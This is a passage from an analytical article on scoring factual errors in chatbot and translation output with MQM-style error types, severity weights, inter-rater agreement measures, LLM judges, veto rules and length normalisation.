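A question can also contain a false premise. Someone might ask in which year Marie Curie won her third Nobel Prize, although she won only two. A model that names a year has accepted the premise and invented a date. A translator translating the same question would be right to keep the premise, so keeping it should not count as an error under MQM. Wu and colleagues test a related weakness with questions about fictional universities, awards and festivals, where the model should recognize that it lacks the information.

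Unjustified confidence is easy to judge only when there is a source to compare against. If a document says that a drug may help and the summary says that it does, the summary misrepresents the document. Without a source, the right degree of confidence depends on the available evidence, and a guess stated with certainty can still be true. It makes sense to record confidence separately from the error type, since the same wrong date can be given with or without a warning that it may be wrong.

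Refusals are hard to score as errors because an answer that makes no claims has no factual errors. A model that declined every question would have an error rate of zero. The closest MQM type is *untranslated*, an accuracy error for content that the translator should have translated but left in the original language. Evaluators could similarly penalize a model for declining a question that it should have answered, but they would then have to decide how many minor errors a missing answer should count as. Reporting the number of refusals next to the errors is simpler.

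### Statements that are true and still mislead

Reiter gives the example of a basketball report that says Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and Isaiah Thomas "added" 15. Thomas did score 15 points, but for the opposing team. Reiter and two co-authors call this a context error. An evaluator who checked each claim separately would find nothing wrong, because both players scored the points reported.

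Reiter would count any statement as a hallucination if it leads the reader to believe something untrue. There is a good case for this, because people act on what they believe after reading a text, and whether each sentence was literally true matters little to them. The 2018 MQM draft also covered such errors. One of its Verity examples is an advertisement, translated for Sweden, that describes special offers available only in Germany. The draft calls the text misleading, even though the offers are real and the translation may be perfect.

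Whether a true statement misleads depends on who reads it. A Grizzlies fan would know that Thomas played for the other side. Readers can also disagree about whether a statement is literally true. In one of Reiter's cases, people disagreed about a claim that a team's "frontcourt" did most of the damage, because some took the word to mean three players and others two. In another, a text calls a tourist attraction 10 km away "close", which is fair to someone with a car but less so to someone on foot.

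Reiter's rule would be easier to apply if the benchmark specified a reader and annotators had to write down the false belief that this reader would form. For the match report, the false belief would be "Thomas plays for the Grizzlies". A second annotator could then check whether the belief is false and whether the text suggests it. If the first annotator can't state a false belief, the statement probably shouldn't count as an error.

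### Typologies made for generated text

Researchers have also designed error typologies for computer-generated text. In *Towards a Consensus Taxonomy for Annotating Errors in Automatically Generated Text*, Huidrom and Belz (2023) reviewed research on errors of meaning and content in such text and noted that researchers had tailored their taxonomies to different tasks. A common taxonomy is still hard to find, partly because researchers sort errors by different principles, sometimes under the same names.

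Two papers define *intrinsic* and *extrinsic hallucination* differently, one by what the error conflicts with and the other by its cause. Cossio defines an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the text the user provided, and an extrinsic one as inconsistent with the training data or with reality. *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (2025), which proposes a taxonomy of hallucinations in translation, attributes intrinsic hallucinations to flawed reasoning and extrinsic ones to wrong or missing knowledge. If a model knows the right date but misreads it in a document, with no flaw in its reasoning, the error is intrinsic under Cossio's definition but fits neither of the other paper's descriptions well.

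The meaning of "hallucination" has broadened in translation research. According to *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, earlier work distinguished translations only partly related to the source from those completely unrelated to it. The term now covers many more failures, including factual inaccuracies, so hallucination counts from the two periods measure different things.

Cossio's taxonomy classifies some errors by form, such as fabricated entities, some by subject, such as legal inaccuracies and financial misinformation, and some by task, such as code generation. This is fine for a survey of errors but would cause problems in a scoring scheme. An invented court ruling is both a fabrication and a legal inaccuracy, so an annotator who marked both would count one error twice. Under the rules of the 2013 MQM list, annotators could give each error only one type, and they had to choose the more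 specific type if one was a special case of the other.

Wu and colleagues sort failures by cause in PRISM, whose 9,448 test items fall into four groups: wrong or outdated stored knowledge, missing knowledge, bad reasoning from the right facts, and ignored instructions. This can help developers decide whether to fix a model's knowledge or its reasoning. It is less useful for judging harm, because a wrong dose is equally harmful to a patient whatever caused the model's error.

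PRISM's overall score is the unweighted average of the rates for the four groups, with no separate weight for severity. One set of instruction-following tasks requires the model to avoid commas, and failing such a task counts toward the same overall hallucination score as stating a falsehood. This is hard to justify if the score is meant to help users judge how far they can trust what a model says.

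Other researchers do grade errors. Rawte and colleagues label category and degree separately, while RxScribe Bench sorts its error types into severity tiers. Cossio's legal, financial and defamation categories suggest severity through their subject, but some legal inaccuracies, such as a wrong date for a famous nineteenth-century trial, may not matter to anyone.

W3C's glossary treats the type, severity level and root cause of an error as three separate attributes. Evaluators of factual claims would benefit from keeping them separate, even if they replace most of the types. They could then use the root cause to improve the model and the severity level to warn its users, without assuming that either determines the other.

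Adding all the missing types to one long list can increase false alarms. In *Rubric-as-Experts*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) had language models look for errors in translations using shorter or longer lists of MQM subtypes. With a full list, the models found more real errors but also flagged much more correct text. Choosing the types and the length of the list to suit each translation gave the best results. Human annotators may react differently, but the finding is a reason to give an LLM judge different lists for summaries and open questions.

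### Can the type stand in for severity?

Evaluators could save a lot of work by giving each error type a fixed weight instead of assigning severity levels. For example, they might always deduct 25 points for an invented source and 1 point for a wrong date. Wang's ERRORQUAKE provides some support for this idea, reporting a link between fabrication and high severity.

Most types include both harmless and dangerous errors. The 2018 draft gives two examples of *End-user suitability*, a subtype of Verity. In one, a text assumes knowledge of particle physics that its readers lack, so they will probably be confused. In the other, someone following instructions for repairing a device risks damaging it badly and getting hurt. No single weight for this subtype could suit both errors.

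Different types can also be equally severe. *Critical error categories and examples*, a guide for labeling machine translations, includes critical mistranslations, critical hallucinations and critical deletions, so we can tell little about how bad an error is from knowing which of the three it is.

A fixed weight for each error type can be right on average and still hide large differences between models. Suppose two models each invent ten sources. The first model's inventions include nine minor errors and one critical error, and the second's include five of each. With the current MQM default weights of 1 for a minor error and 25 for a critical one, the first model gets 9 + 25 = 34 points and the second gets 5 + 125 = 130. The average is 8.2 points per invention, so an evaluator who gave every invention that weight would give both models 82 points and miss a nearly fourfold difference.

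The shortcut would have been harmless if both models had the same share of critical errors among their inventions. More generally, type weights give the same totals as severity weights if each type's average severity is the same for every model and the evaluator uses that average as the type's weight. Evaluators can check whether the averages match by grading a sample of each model's errors by hand. If the averages differ for one type, they can grade each error of that type and use fixed weights for the rest.

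The kind of information an error affects is most likely to be a reasonable guide to severity when everyone uses the output for the same purpose. On a prescription, for example, an invented drug is nearly always more dangerous than an invented administrative detail. But a general chatbot may give the same wrong boiling point to a student writing an essay and to a technician setting up a distillation, and the error could do more harm in the distillation.

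## Do raters agree on how severe an error is?

An error's type is a poor guide to its severity, so someone has to grade each error, and graders may disagree. Translation researchers have long measured *inter-rater agreement*, or how closely independent annotators match when they label the same text, and they usually find that it is low. Much of the disagreement is about whether there is an error at all, and few studies measure agreement on severity separately.

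### Three measures of agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of labels that match, but it is misleading when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose two raters grade the same 100 errors, and each calls 90 minor and 10 major. If they agree on only two of the major errors, their labels still match 84% of the time. If they had assigned the same numbers of labels at random, their labels would match 82% of the time on average.

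*Cohen's kappa* corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.11, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Correcting for chance matters most when a label is rare, as critical errors usually are.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is also 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, but it works with any number of raters and with missing labels. It can also give more weight to larger disagreements, which suits severity ratings because minor versus critical is a larger disagreement than minor versus major. Basic kappa counts both disagreements equally.

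*Intraclass correlation* measures agreement on numerical scores, such as penalty totals. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the texts rather than the raters. Suppose one rater gives three texts 10, 20 and 30 points, and another gives them 20, 30 and 40. The consistency version of the measure is a perfect 1, because the raters always differ by the same amount, but the absolute-agreement version is only 0.67. Consistency is enough for ranking models if the same raters score them all, but a published error rate needs absolute agreement.

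### From finding an error to grading it

*Assessing Inter-Annotator Agreement for Translation Error Annotation* (Lommel, Popović and Burchardt, 2014) reports how well professional translators agreed when they marked MQM errors in 150 sentences for each of four language pairs. Average kappa ranged from 0.25 to 0.34 across the pairs, below the minimum of 0.85 that the paper says most tasks require. In the Spanish-to-English sentences, one translator found 98 errors and another found 255.

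Some of the disagreement was only about where an error began and ended. Two translators agreed that "había sido" ("had been") was a mistake for "had gone", but one marked both words and the other only "sido". Such disagreement hardly matters for factual errors, and evaluators can mostly avoid it by splitting answers into claims before anyone labels them.

Agreement has not improved much since. In *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2024), annotators received two rounds of training with feedback before they marked errors in eight translation tasks. The average kappa was 0.32 for whole segments, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.56 for the marked words.

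*Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems* (Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena, 2018) compared two annotators' error labels for three systems' Croatian translations of 100 English sentences. The labels were compared sentence by sentence, so the exact boundaries of an error didn't matter. Agreement (kappa) was 0.64 on whether a sentence contained any error and 0.51 on the types of error. The annotators had similar training and sometimes discussed difficult sentences, so fully independent annotators would probably have agreed less.

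Agreement on whether a sentence contained an error fell from 0.80 for the worst system to 0.51 for the best. Klubička and colleagues suspect that a better system's errors are more debatable. If so, raters may also agree less about chatbots' errors as the obvious ones disappear.

Unlike these studies, *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) gives a separate figure for severity. The researchers compared two sets of MQM labels for the same English-to-German translations, one from their own raters and one from WMT 2023. They also asked raters to repeat their work after two months.

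| What had to match | Two groups of raters | Same raters, two months apart |
|---|---|---|
| At least part of the marked text | 50.2% | 29.3% |
| Marked text and error type | 24.1% | 18.9% |
| Marked text and severity | 23.7% | 16.9% |
| Marked text, type and severity | 10.0% | 11.6% |

When both groups marked the same text, they gave it the same severity 47% of the time (23.7 ÷ 50.2), although nearly all the choices were between minor and major. Each group called about two-thirds of its errors minor, and random labels in those proportions would match about 56% of the time. The errors that both groups found may have had a different mix of severities, so the raters didn't necessarily do worse than chance, but there is little sign that they did better.

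The two columns are hard to compare because the WMT raters marked 3.37 errors per segment and the other group only 0.53. When a group marks more text, its marks are more likely to overlap with anyone else's.

Raters disagree less when they can see another rater's labels. For *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave professional translators finished annotations to correct, without saying who had made them. The translators left unchanged 81–83% of the errors they had marked themselves and 62–67% of those marked by someone else. They deleted 21–25% of the other person's errors and changed the type, severity or boundaries of 12–13%. They therefore changed the severity of at most about one in six of the other person's errors that they kept.

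That looks far better than the comparison by Kocmi and colleagues, but raters also tend to accept labels that are already there. The researchers planted false major errors in one document for each language pair. On average, raters left 13% of them unchanged in Chinese-to-English translations and 25% in English-to-German ones, but one rater left 79% unchanged.

Reviewing was most useful for finding missed errors. Even when translators reviewed their own work, they marked 30–41% more errors than they had at first. For factual errors, it would be sensible for annotators to build a shared list first and then grade the severity of each error without seeing anyone else's grades, so that their agreement on severity would be easy to measure.

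Raters also mark errors more consistently when they see outputs side by side. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) examined errors that two translations of the same text had in common. Raters marked these errors consistently in 27% of cases when they saw one Chinese-to-English translation at a time, and in 67% when they saw both together. When the marks also had to match in type and severity, the figures were 24% and 67%. A rater who notices the same error twice therefore seems to grade it fairly consistently, at least within one project. The raters in the study by Kocmi and colleagues were less consistent over two months, giving the same severity to 58% of the errors that they marked both times.

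### Where the line between minor and major falls

Some raters are harsher than others. In the 2020 WMT data that Freitag and colleagues collected, six professionals rated each language pair. Each rater's average penalty was within about 20% of the mean for English to German and about 30% for Chinese to English.

The harshest Chinese-to-English rater gave 6.27 points per segment and the most lenient gave 3.50, a much wider gap than the one between the best and worst machine translation systems, which scored 5.03 and 5.85. The raters worked on different sets of documents, which may explain part of the spread. Still, if a different rater had scored each system, the choice of rater could easily have decided the ranking. Freitag and colleagues avoided this by having each rater score all ten systems' translations of a document.

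Raters marked 12.1% of errors as major in translations from English to German and 46.7% in translations from Chinese to English. The gap also appears within single error types, so the mix of types explains little of it. For example, raters called 27.2% of mistranslations into German major, compared with 71.5% of those into English.

Freitag and colleagues think that Chinese to English is the harder task, and the scores of human translators support this. Major errors accounted for 0.22 and 0.28 penalty points per segment in two professional translations into German, and for 2.71 and 2.81 in two into English. But a tenfold difference seems too large to attribute to difficulty alone. The raters of the English translations may also have been quicker to call an error major.

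The total number of errors supports the same conclusion. The published scores and weights imply that the machine translations had about 1.8 errors per segment in German and 1.9 in English, but only about 0.2 per segment were major in German, compared with 0.9 in English. A harder task would normally produce more errors as well as worse ones. This evidence is not conclusive, because segments differ in length, raters could mark at most five errors in each, and a mistake in translating between two very different languages may be more likely to change the meaning.

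All the raters were native speakers of the language they were reading, so different people graded the German and English translations. Later data also suggest that the share of major errors can vary within a language pair. In the 2023 WMT labels that Kocmi and colleagues used, a third of the English-to-German errors were major, nearly three times the share in 2020. Machine translation had hardly become worse in those three years, although the texts had changed.

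The gap probably has more than one cause, and these data don't show how much each contributed. We could find out with a simple experiment in which both groups of raters grade the same list of errors, described in a language they all read ("the translation doubles the dose"). If one group still called far more of them major, the difference would come from the raters.

The gap has a large effect on scores. If a minor error counts as 1 point and a major error as 5, 100 errors add up to 148 points when 12.1% are major and 287 points when 46.7% are. A chatbot tested in two languages by two teams could therefore look almost twice as bad in one language as in the other, even with the same number of errors in each.

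### Does the problem go away with more text?

The MQM Council responds to such findings by calling low agreement "not a bug, but a feature". In their 2024 paper on scoring, Lommel and colleagues argue that language is ambiguous and its interpretation depends on the reader's background, so two linguists will naturally disagree about a sentence. With training, they tend to agree on larger samples. Lommel and colleagues say that low agreement does little harm once a sample reaches about 300 words. But they also cite earlier work in which a stable rating needed more than 200 sentences, or 3,400 words.

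There is good evidence that raters agree more when they score more text. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) measured how similarly pairs of raters ranked translation systems, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. For rankings based on single documents, tau averaged 0.40 for English to German and 0.29 for English to Chinese. For rankings based on all the documents that both raters had scored, it rose to 0.69 and 0.85.

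However, a reliable ranking takes far more than 300 words. Freitag and colleagues estimated that coming close to the ranking from their full data (a tau of 0.9) would require 951 segment ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English.

Scoring more text also removes only random disagreement. Suppose two raters each find 20 errors in every 1,000 words, but one calls 2 of them major and the other calls 8 major. If minor errors count 1 point and major errors 5, the raters give 28 and 52 points per 1,000 words. After 100,000 words, their scores will still be 28 and 52, only estimated more precisely. Riley and colleagues (2024) found differences of this kind between raters who scored the same translations. After inspecting the data, they suspected that errors one rater called minor were often called major by another.

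They strongly recommend giving all systems' outputs for a text to the same rater. They also recommend, less firmly, subtracting each rater's average from that rater's scores and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. This puts harsh and lenient raters on the same scale. The adjusted scores help rank models but can't be used to report an overall error rate, because they no longer show how many errors there were.

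Even when the same rater scores every model, some comparisons can depend on how strict that rater is. In the invented example from the first section, model A made 100 minor errors per 1,000 responses and model B made 40. If a stricter rater called one in five of these errors major, A would gain 20 major errors per 1,000 responses and B would gain 8.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Major or worse, original rater | 11 | 19 |
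| Minor errors that the stricter rater calls major | 20 | 8 |
| Major or worse, stricter rater | 31 | 27 |

Model A does better at this threshold with the original rater, but B does better with the stricter one. The stricter rater applied the same standard to both models, but A had more minor errors to upgrade. Testing the models on more questions would only make each rater's ranking more certain. Publishing separate results for the strictest and most lenient raters would be more useful, because readers could see whether both produce the same ranking.

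Raters can also agree and all be wrong. If none of them knows that two drugs interact dangerously, they may all rate a false claim that the combination is safe as a minor error. Kappa would then be high, and only a pharmacist or a record of patient outcomes would reveal the mistake.

### What Error Span Annotation changes

In Error Span Annotation (ESA), the simpler WMT protocol, raters mark errors and then give an overall score. Kocmi and colleagues tested it on translations by 12 systems and one human, using a group of bilingual speakers and a separate group of translators.

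The two groups of ESA raters agreed more closely than the two groups of MQM raters. Their segment scores had a correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.28 for MQM, and a Kendall's tau of 0.25, compared with 0.12. The comparison somewhat favors ESA, because the two MQM groups used different software and saw the translations in a different order. When raters repeated their work after two months, ESA had a higher correlation than MQM (0.40 vs. 0.19) but a lower tau (0.15 vs. 0.21).

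These measures also ignore any constant difference in harshness. One ESA group marked 0.45 errors per segment and the other marked 1.00, but the second group gave the higher average score (84.5 versus 81.8). A reader who saw only the error counts would think the second group had judged the translations much worse.

Kocmi and colleagues also replaced parts of some translations with random words to see whether raters were paying attention. ESA raters scored the damaged version lower than the original 86% of the time, but they marked the random words as errors only 56% of the time, compared with 76% for MQM raters. These missed errors matter little for ranking translation systems, because an ESA rater can lower the score without marking anything, but they would matter a great deal to a hospital that wanted to count a chatbot's dangerous errors.

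Asking for an overall judgment doesn't guarantee agreement. Yan and colleagues showed six experts 40 pairs of translations, each with one by GPT-4 and one by a professional, and asked which was better. Most pairs of experts agreed about 50–70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Language models as judges of severity

An LLM judge could grade thousands of errors, so it would be useful to know whether it grades them as people do. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Chinese descriptions of photographs. Each description got one detail wrong: a person's age or gender, or the color or type of their clothing. Twenty-five university students rated the descriptions from 0 to 100, comparing them either with the photograph or with a correct description. Four language models did the same, although two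 could process only text.

On average, people gave the lowest ratings to gender errors, followed by color, age and clothing type. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 also rated gender errors lowest, but they rated color errors too leniently. With text alone, people rated color errors about 12 points lower than age errors, while GPT-4o rated them about 1 point higher. Only Doubao, a model from ByteDance, reproduced the human order, and only with text alone. Its ratings still separated the types less clearly than people's did.

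DeepSeek-V3's ratings correlated with people's at 0.78 in the text-only test, the highest of the four, even though it put color and age in the wrong order. A judge can therefore correlate well with human ratings overall and still be consistently wrong about one type of error.

People's ranking of errors is not very stable either. In the earlier experiment that Sun and colleagues adapted, people rated color errors the worst, followed by gender, clothing type and age. Both experiments measured judgments of a description's quality, not of harm. A wrong shirt color rarely hurts anyone, so the results are little evidence of whether a model can tell a dangerous error in a dose from a harmless error in a date. Newer models may do better than these four.

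A judge can also be too harsh overall. Kim (2025), in *RUBRIC-MQM*, gave GPT-4o Chinese-to-English translations with the errors highlighted and asked for the type and severity of each. Half the errors were minor and half major, but the model called 64% major and only 19% minor, and gave no usable answer for most of the rest. It matched the human severity label 53% of the time. When the highlighted text contained no error, the model never marked it as correct, perhaps because the highlighting suggested that something was wrong.

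Asking the model for a score based on a detailed rubric raised the share of its "major" labels that were correct from 62% to 76%, but it still recognized only 12% of the flawless passages. A judge with this bias would act like the stricter rater of models A and B, and could reverse a ranking even if it applied the same standard to both models.

Judges that have to find the errors themselves can also miss many or flag correct text. In the re-annotation study, human raters marked 2.7 times as many errors as the two automatic systems, which used GPT-4 and a version of Gemini 1.0. *The Devil is in the Errors* (Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues, 2023) found that an older judge, Google's PaLM-2, could flag more than half of the words in major errors but also flagged a lot of correct text.

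Jing, Billa and Godbout (2025) studied something closer to factual errors in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*. They had language models use a graded rubric to score how faithful travel texts were to their sources, and concluded that GPT-4 could accurately judge whether the two were consistent. But a model that detects an inconsistency may still misjudge how seriously it would affect the traveler. A wrong checkout time and a wrong visa rule both contradict the source, but only the visa error is likely to get someone turned away at a border.

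Before relying on an LLM judge for severity, evaluators should have people with relevant expertise grade a few hundred of the errors the judge has graded. They should then compare the two sets of labels at each severity level, separately for each model under test. This would show if the judge rated a fifth of all minor errors as more severe than the experts did, which a single correlation could easily hide.

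## Can many small errors add up to one serious error?

Even if raters agreed on the severity of every error, a penalty total would still depend on two assumptions about how errors combine. Under MQM's default weights, 25 minor errors count as much as one critical error. Because evaluators also divide the total by the length of the text, a text that is ten times as long can contain ten times as many errors and still get the same score.

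The first assumption makes sense if each minor error has a small chance of causing serious harm. If one wrong date in 25 made someone miss a court deadline, 25 wrong dates would on average do as much harm as one error that always did. But if the wrong dates are all in footnotes that nobody acts on, no number of them would do as much harm as one missed deadline. MQM defines a minor error as one with "limited impact", which covers both cases.

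Minor errors can also compound. A nurse who uses a slightly wrong body weight and a slightly wrong drug concentration may calculate an unsafe dose, although either error alone would have been harmless. The two errors add 2 points to the penalty total whether or not anyone uses both figures in the same calculation.

### Do penalty points match overall judgments?

In *Assessing the Impact of Translation Errors on Machine Translation Quality*, Federico, Negri and colleagues (2014) tested how errors combine within a sentence. For each language (Chinese, Arabic and Russian), three professional translators rated machine translations of several hundred English sentences on a scale from 1 to 5, and a fourth marked wrong words, missing words, wrong word order and wrong word forms.

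Different types of error together often lowered ratings by less than the sum of their separate effects. In Chinese, a certain increase in wrong words lowered the rating by 1.27 points, and a similar increase in missing words lowered it by 1.76. Both together lowered it by 2.03 points, rather than the sum of 3.03. The rating scale may explain part of this gap, since a sentence already rated close to 1 can't fall much further.

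The discounts made little difference to predictions. A model that included them was off from the Chinese ratings by an average of 0.57 points, compared with 0.58 for a model that used only the total amount of error. However, both models used a logarithmic scale, on which each further error matters less, and the researchers found this scale fitted the ratings better. The study didn't grade errors by severity, so it can't show whether 25 minor errors equal a critical one.

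Penalty points can match overall judgments of whole texts more closely than some critics suggest. In *Different Methods of Evaluating Student Translations*, Waddington (2001) had five teachers mark 64 students' translations of the same newspaper editorial in several ways. One method deducted 1 point for a minor error and 2 for a serious one, another deducted more if an error affected more of the text, and a third asked for an overall mark. Waddington found a close match between points-off scores and overall judgments. *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation* (Gladkoff, Han and Gasova, 2025) cites this study and one from 1999 for the claim that points-off scores alone correlate poorly with overall judgments.

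The marks from the two points-off methods correlated with the overall marks at 0.85 and 0.82. All the methods also tracked a separate measure of the students' translation ability about equally well, and Waddington concluded that they were equally valid. But this was an easy test for adding up error points. Every student translated the same 330 words, so length couldn't distort the scores, and an editorial about the Spanish language offers few chances for a dangerous mistake.

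### How many errors quality managers will accept

The second assumption, that tolerance grows in proportion to length, has less support. Gladkoff and colleagues asked quality managers at three large institutions how many minor errors they would accept in samples of 1 to 20 pages, at 250 words per page. They told the managers to rely on intuition rather than calculation. They presented the lengths in random order, hid earlier answers and repeated two lengths to check for consistency.

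At all three institutions, the number of acceptable errors rose more slowly than the number of pages. The table shows the published answers from one institution, and the last column gives the values of the curve Gladkoff and colleagues fitted to them.

| Pages | Minor errors accepted | Errors per page | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
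| 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.9 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.4 | 8.5 |

Up to five pages, the answers are exactly proportional to length, which is what the usual formula assumes. They flatten only after that. The curve is logarithmic:

errors allowed = a × ln(1 + b × length)

Here *a* sets how lenient the standard is overall, and *b* sets how soon the curve flattens. An evaluator can calculate both from the number of errors a client would accept at two text lengths. If a client accepts 2 minor errors in 250 words and 5 in 1,000, *a* is 3.688 and *b* is 0.00288. The curve then allows about 8.4 errors in 3,000 words, while a proportional rule of 5 errors per 1,000 words would allow 15. A 3,000-word translation with 9 penalty points would therefore fail under the curve and pass under the proportional rule.

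Two answers are a weak basis for such a curve. If the client had accepted 4 errors in 1,000 words instead of 5, the allowance for 3,000 words would be 5.9. If the client had accepted 6, it would be 11.6. An intuitive guess could easily vary by one error in either direction, and that range is enough to roughly double the allowance. Gladkoff and colleagues sensibly recommend using more than two answers.

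More importantly, these are the opinions of experts at three organizations, not measurements of how readers react to errors. Gladkoff and colleagues acknowledge this and call for controlled experiments. Lommel and colleagues offer some evidence from people judging real translations. They quote a large translation buyer that asked its evaluators to say when a score differed from their own impression. The scores were too harsh on very short samples and too lenient on very long ones. Evaluators might fail a one-page sample for one major error, but they would fail a seven-page sample for three or four, not seven.

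Gladkoff and colleagues offer two psychological explanations. The first is that people become less sensitive to each further error, as they do to each further increase in a loud noise. This seems to predict the opposite of what the managers said, because someone who barely notices the ninth error should be more willing to accept it. The second, that errors wear the reader down, fits better, as does Lommel and colleagues' suggestion that early errors make readers more alert to later ones.

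Both of the better explanations are about one person reading one long text. A model might make 100 minor errors in 1,000 benchmark answers, but in real use those answers would go to many people, few of whom would see enough errors to be worn down. The curve might therefore help in scoring a chatbot's 20-page report, but it would make no sense for a whole benchmark, because adding questions would lower the number of errors allowed per answer.

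The curve also uses the usual severity weights. Gladkoff and colleagues concentrated on minor errors and used these weights to convert more serious errors into an equivalent number of minor ones. Anyone who doubts that a critical error equals 25 minor ones will have the same doubt about the curve.

### When one critical error is enough

A *veto*, the rule that a single critical error fails the text, avoids this conversion. Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, show how much difference a veto can make. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro translated 20 passages by the ancient Greek physician Galen, and specialists gave each error a weight of 1, 5 or 25. Ten passages came from a theoretical work with published English translations, and ten came from a book of drug recipes with no published English translation.

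A translation needed a score of 87 out of 100 to pass. In a passage of 215 words, one critical error lowers the score by 11.6 points, so an otherwise perfect translation would pass with 88.4, but it would fail if there were a veto for critical errors. Adding the veto lowered the pass rate from 96.7% to 86.7% for the theoretical work and from 63.3% to 43.3% for the drug recipes.

The veto also changed how the models compared. Without it, GPT-5 failed on five of the ten drug passages, and Claude and Gemini on three each. With it, GPT-5 and Claude failed on six each and Gemini on five. Ten passages are too few to rank the models, but the example shows that a veto can remove most of an apparent lead.

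Zainaldin and colleagues consider the veto suitable for readers who can't check the Greek. An expert who can spot and correct an isolated critical error may find the score without a veto more useful. The same distinction applies to chatbot users. A lawyer can look up a ruling that a chatbot cites, but a tenant preparing for an eviction hearing may not know how.

A veto fails long answers more often than short ones, even when the model is equally accurate on each claim. If one claim in 1,000 contains a critical error and errors are independent, the chance of failing is 0.5% for an answer with 5 claims, 9.5% for an answer with 100 claims, and 39% for a report with 500 claims.

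A veto, which fails a report for a single critical error, is more likely to fail a long report than a short one with the same error rate. This is partly fair, because a reader who acts on 500 claims takes a bigger risk than one who acts on 5. But a veto doesn't distinguish a report with one critical error from a report with ten. It also favors answers that leave out useful information, since an answer can't fail because of a claim it doesn't make. Evaluators who use a veto should therefore check completeness as well.

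The other weakness of a veto is that one severity label can decide the result. If one rater calls an error major and another critical, a penalty total changes by 20 points, but a veto can turn a pass into a fail. Zainaldin and colleagues had at least two specialists review every translation and settle all their disagreements. That was practical for 60 translations but would be expensive for thousands of answers.

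Nearly every model would fail a veto applied to a whole benchmark, so it makes more sense to apply the veto to each answer and report the share of answers that fail.

### Diluting errors with true sentences

Dividing the penalty by length creates the opposite problem, because a longer answer with the same errors gets a lower penalty. If a chatbot invents a court ruling in a 250-word answer, adding 750 words of accurate background cuts its penalty from 100 points per 1,000 words to 25, even though the answer still contains the invented ruling.

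If the evaluator allows 5 points per 1,000 words, an answer whose only error is critical passes once it is padded to 5,000 words. Under the logarithmic curve, with the settings from the example above, the answer would have to be about 300,000 words long to be allowed the same 25 points. For a single answer of normal length, the curve therefore has the same effect as a veto on critical errors, although it still lets padding offset minor ones.

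Training a model to lower its penalty per 1,000 words would favor long answers full of safe statements, even if the developer didn't intend this. Anyone comparing models on such a score should at least publish the average length of the models' answers.

The usual WMT formula doesn't divide by length. Kocmi and colleagues object that this makes the score depend on the size of the text. In their example, a translation with two major errors gets 10 penalty points, and repeating both the source and the translation raises the penalty to 20. This is a problem when comparing translations of different texts, but less of one when comparing chatbots that all answer the same questions. An answer with four false claims is usually worse for the user than an answer with two, even if it is twice as long.

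When all the models translate the same texts, how the scoring accounts for length may hardly affect their ranking. *LQM* compared its usual per-sentence scores with scores that pooled the errors from all sentences, and both gave consistent rankings. The strongest and weakest models also mostly kept their places when ranked separately on short, medium and long sentences. Answers to open questions can vary much more in length than translations of the same text.

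Automatic graders need a separate check because length can affect their scores even if no formula includes it. *Penalizing Length* (2025) found that automatic translation metrics had a length bias even for error-free translations. The researchers then put an error in the first segment of a passage and added more and more error-free segments. Scores from one metric, MetricX-24, fluctuated less as the passage grew if the first segment had a major error, but a minor error made little difference. Evaluators could run the same test on an LLM judge by adding true sentences to an answer and seeing whether the grade changes.

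### The statistical cost of steep weights

As noted earlier, a high weight for rare critical errors makes a ranking less stable, even if the weight is right. A count of rare, independent errors has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) equal to its expected value. Multiplying the count by a weight multiplies its variance by the square of the weight, and the variances add up:

variance of the penalty total = sum of (severity weight² × expected number of errors)

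For the two invented models, A and B, weights of 1, 5 and 25 give the following results per 1,000 responses.

| Severity level | A: points | A: variance | B: points | B: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Major | 50 | 250 | 75 | 375 |
| Critical | 25 | 625 | 100 | 2,500 |
| Total | 175 | 975 | 215 | 2,915 |

The standard deviation of the total is about 31 for A and 54 for B. Critical errors account for less than half of B's points but 86% of the variance in its total, so B's score depends heavily on whether the test happens to turn up two critical errors or six.

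A leads by 40 points, but the standard deviation of the gap is √(975 + 2,915), or about 62, so the lead could easily be due to chance. To reach the usual 95% level, the gap would have to be at least 1.96 times its standard deviation. The expected gap grows in proportion to the number of responses, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root. The test would therefore need about 9,340 responses from each model for about an even chance of reaching that level, and about 19,100 for an 80% chance.

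A plain count of errors gives a much clearer answer. B has 52 fewer errors than A, and the standard deviation of that gap is only 13, so 1,000 responses are enough to show that B makes fewer errors. But the plain count ignores severity, so it favors B even though B has four times as many critical errors as A.

Some companies use fairly flat weights. *A Bayesian approach to translators' reliability assessment* (2022) describes more than 74,000 translation jobs that the company Translated scored with 1 point for a minor error and 2 for a major one. With a weight of 2 instead of 5, each expected major error adds 4 to the variance of the score instead of 25. The lower weight makes scores steadier only by counting major errors as less serious.

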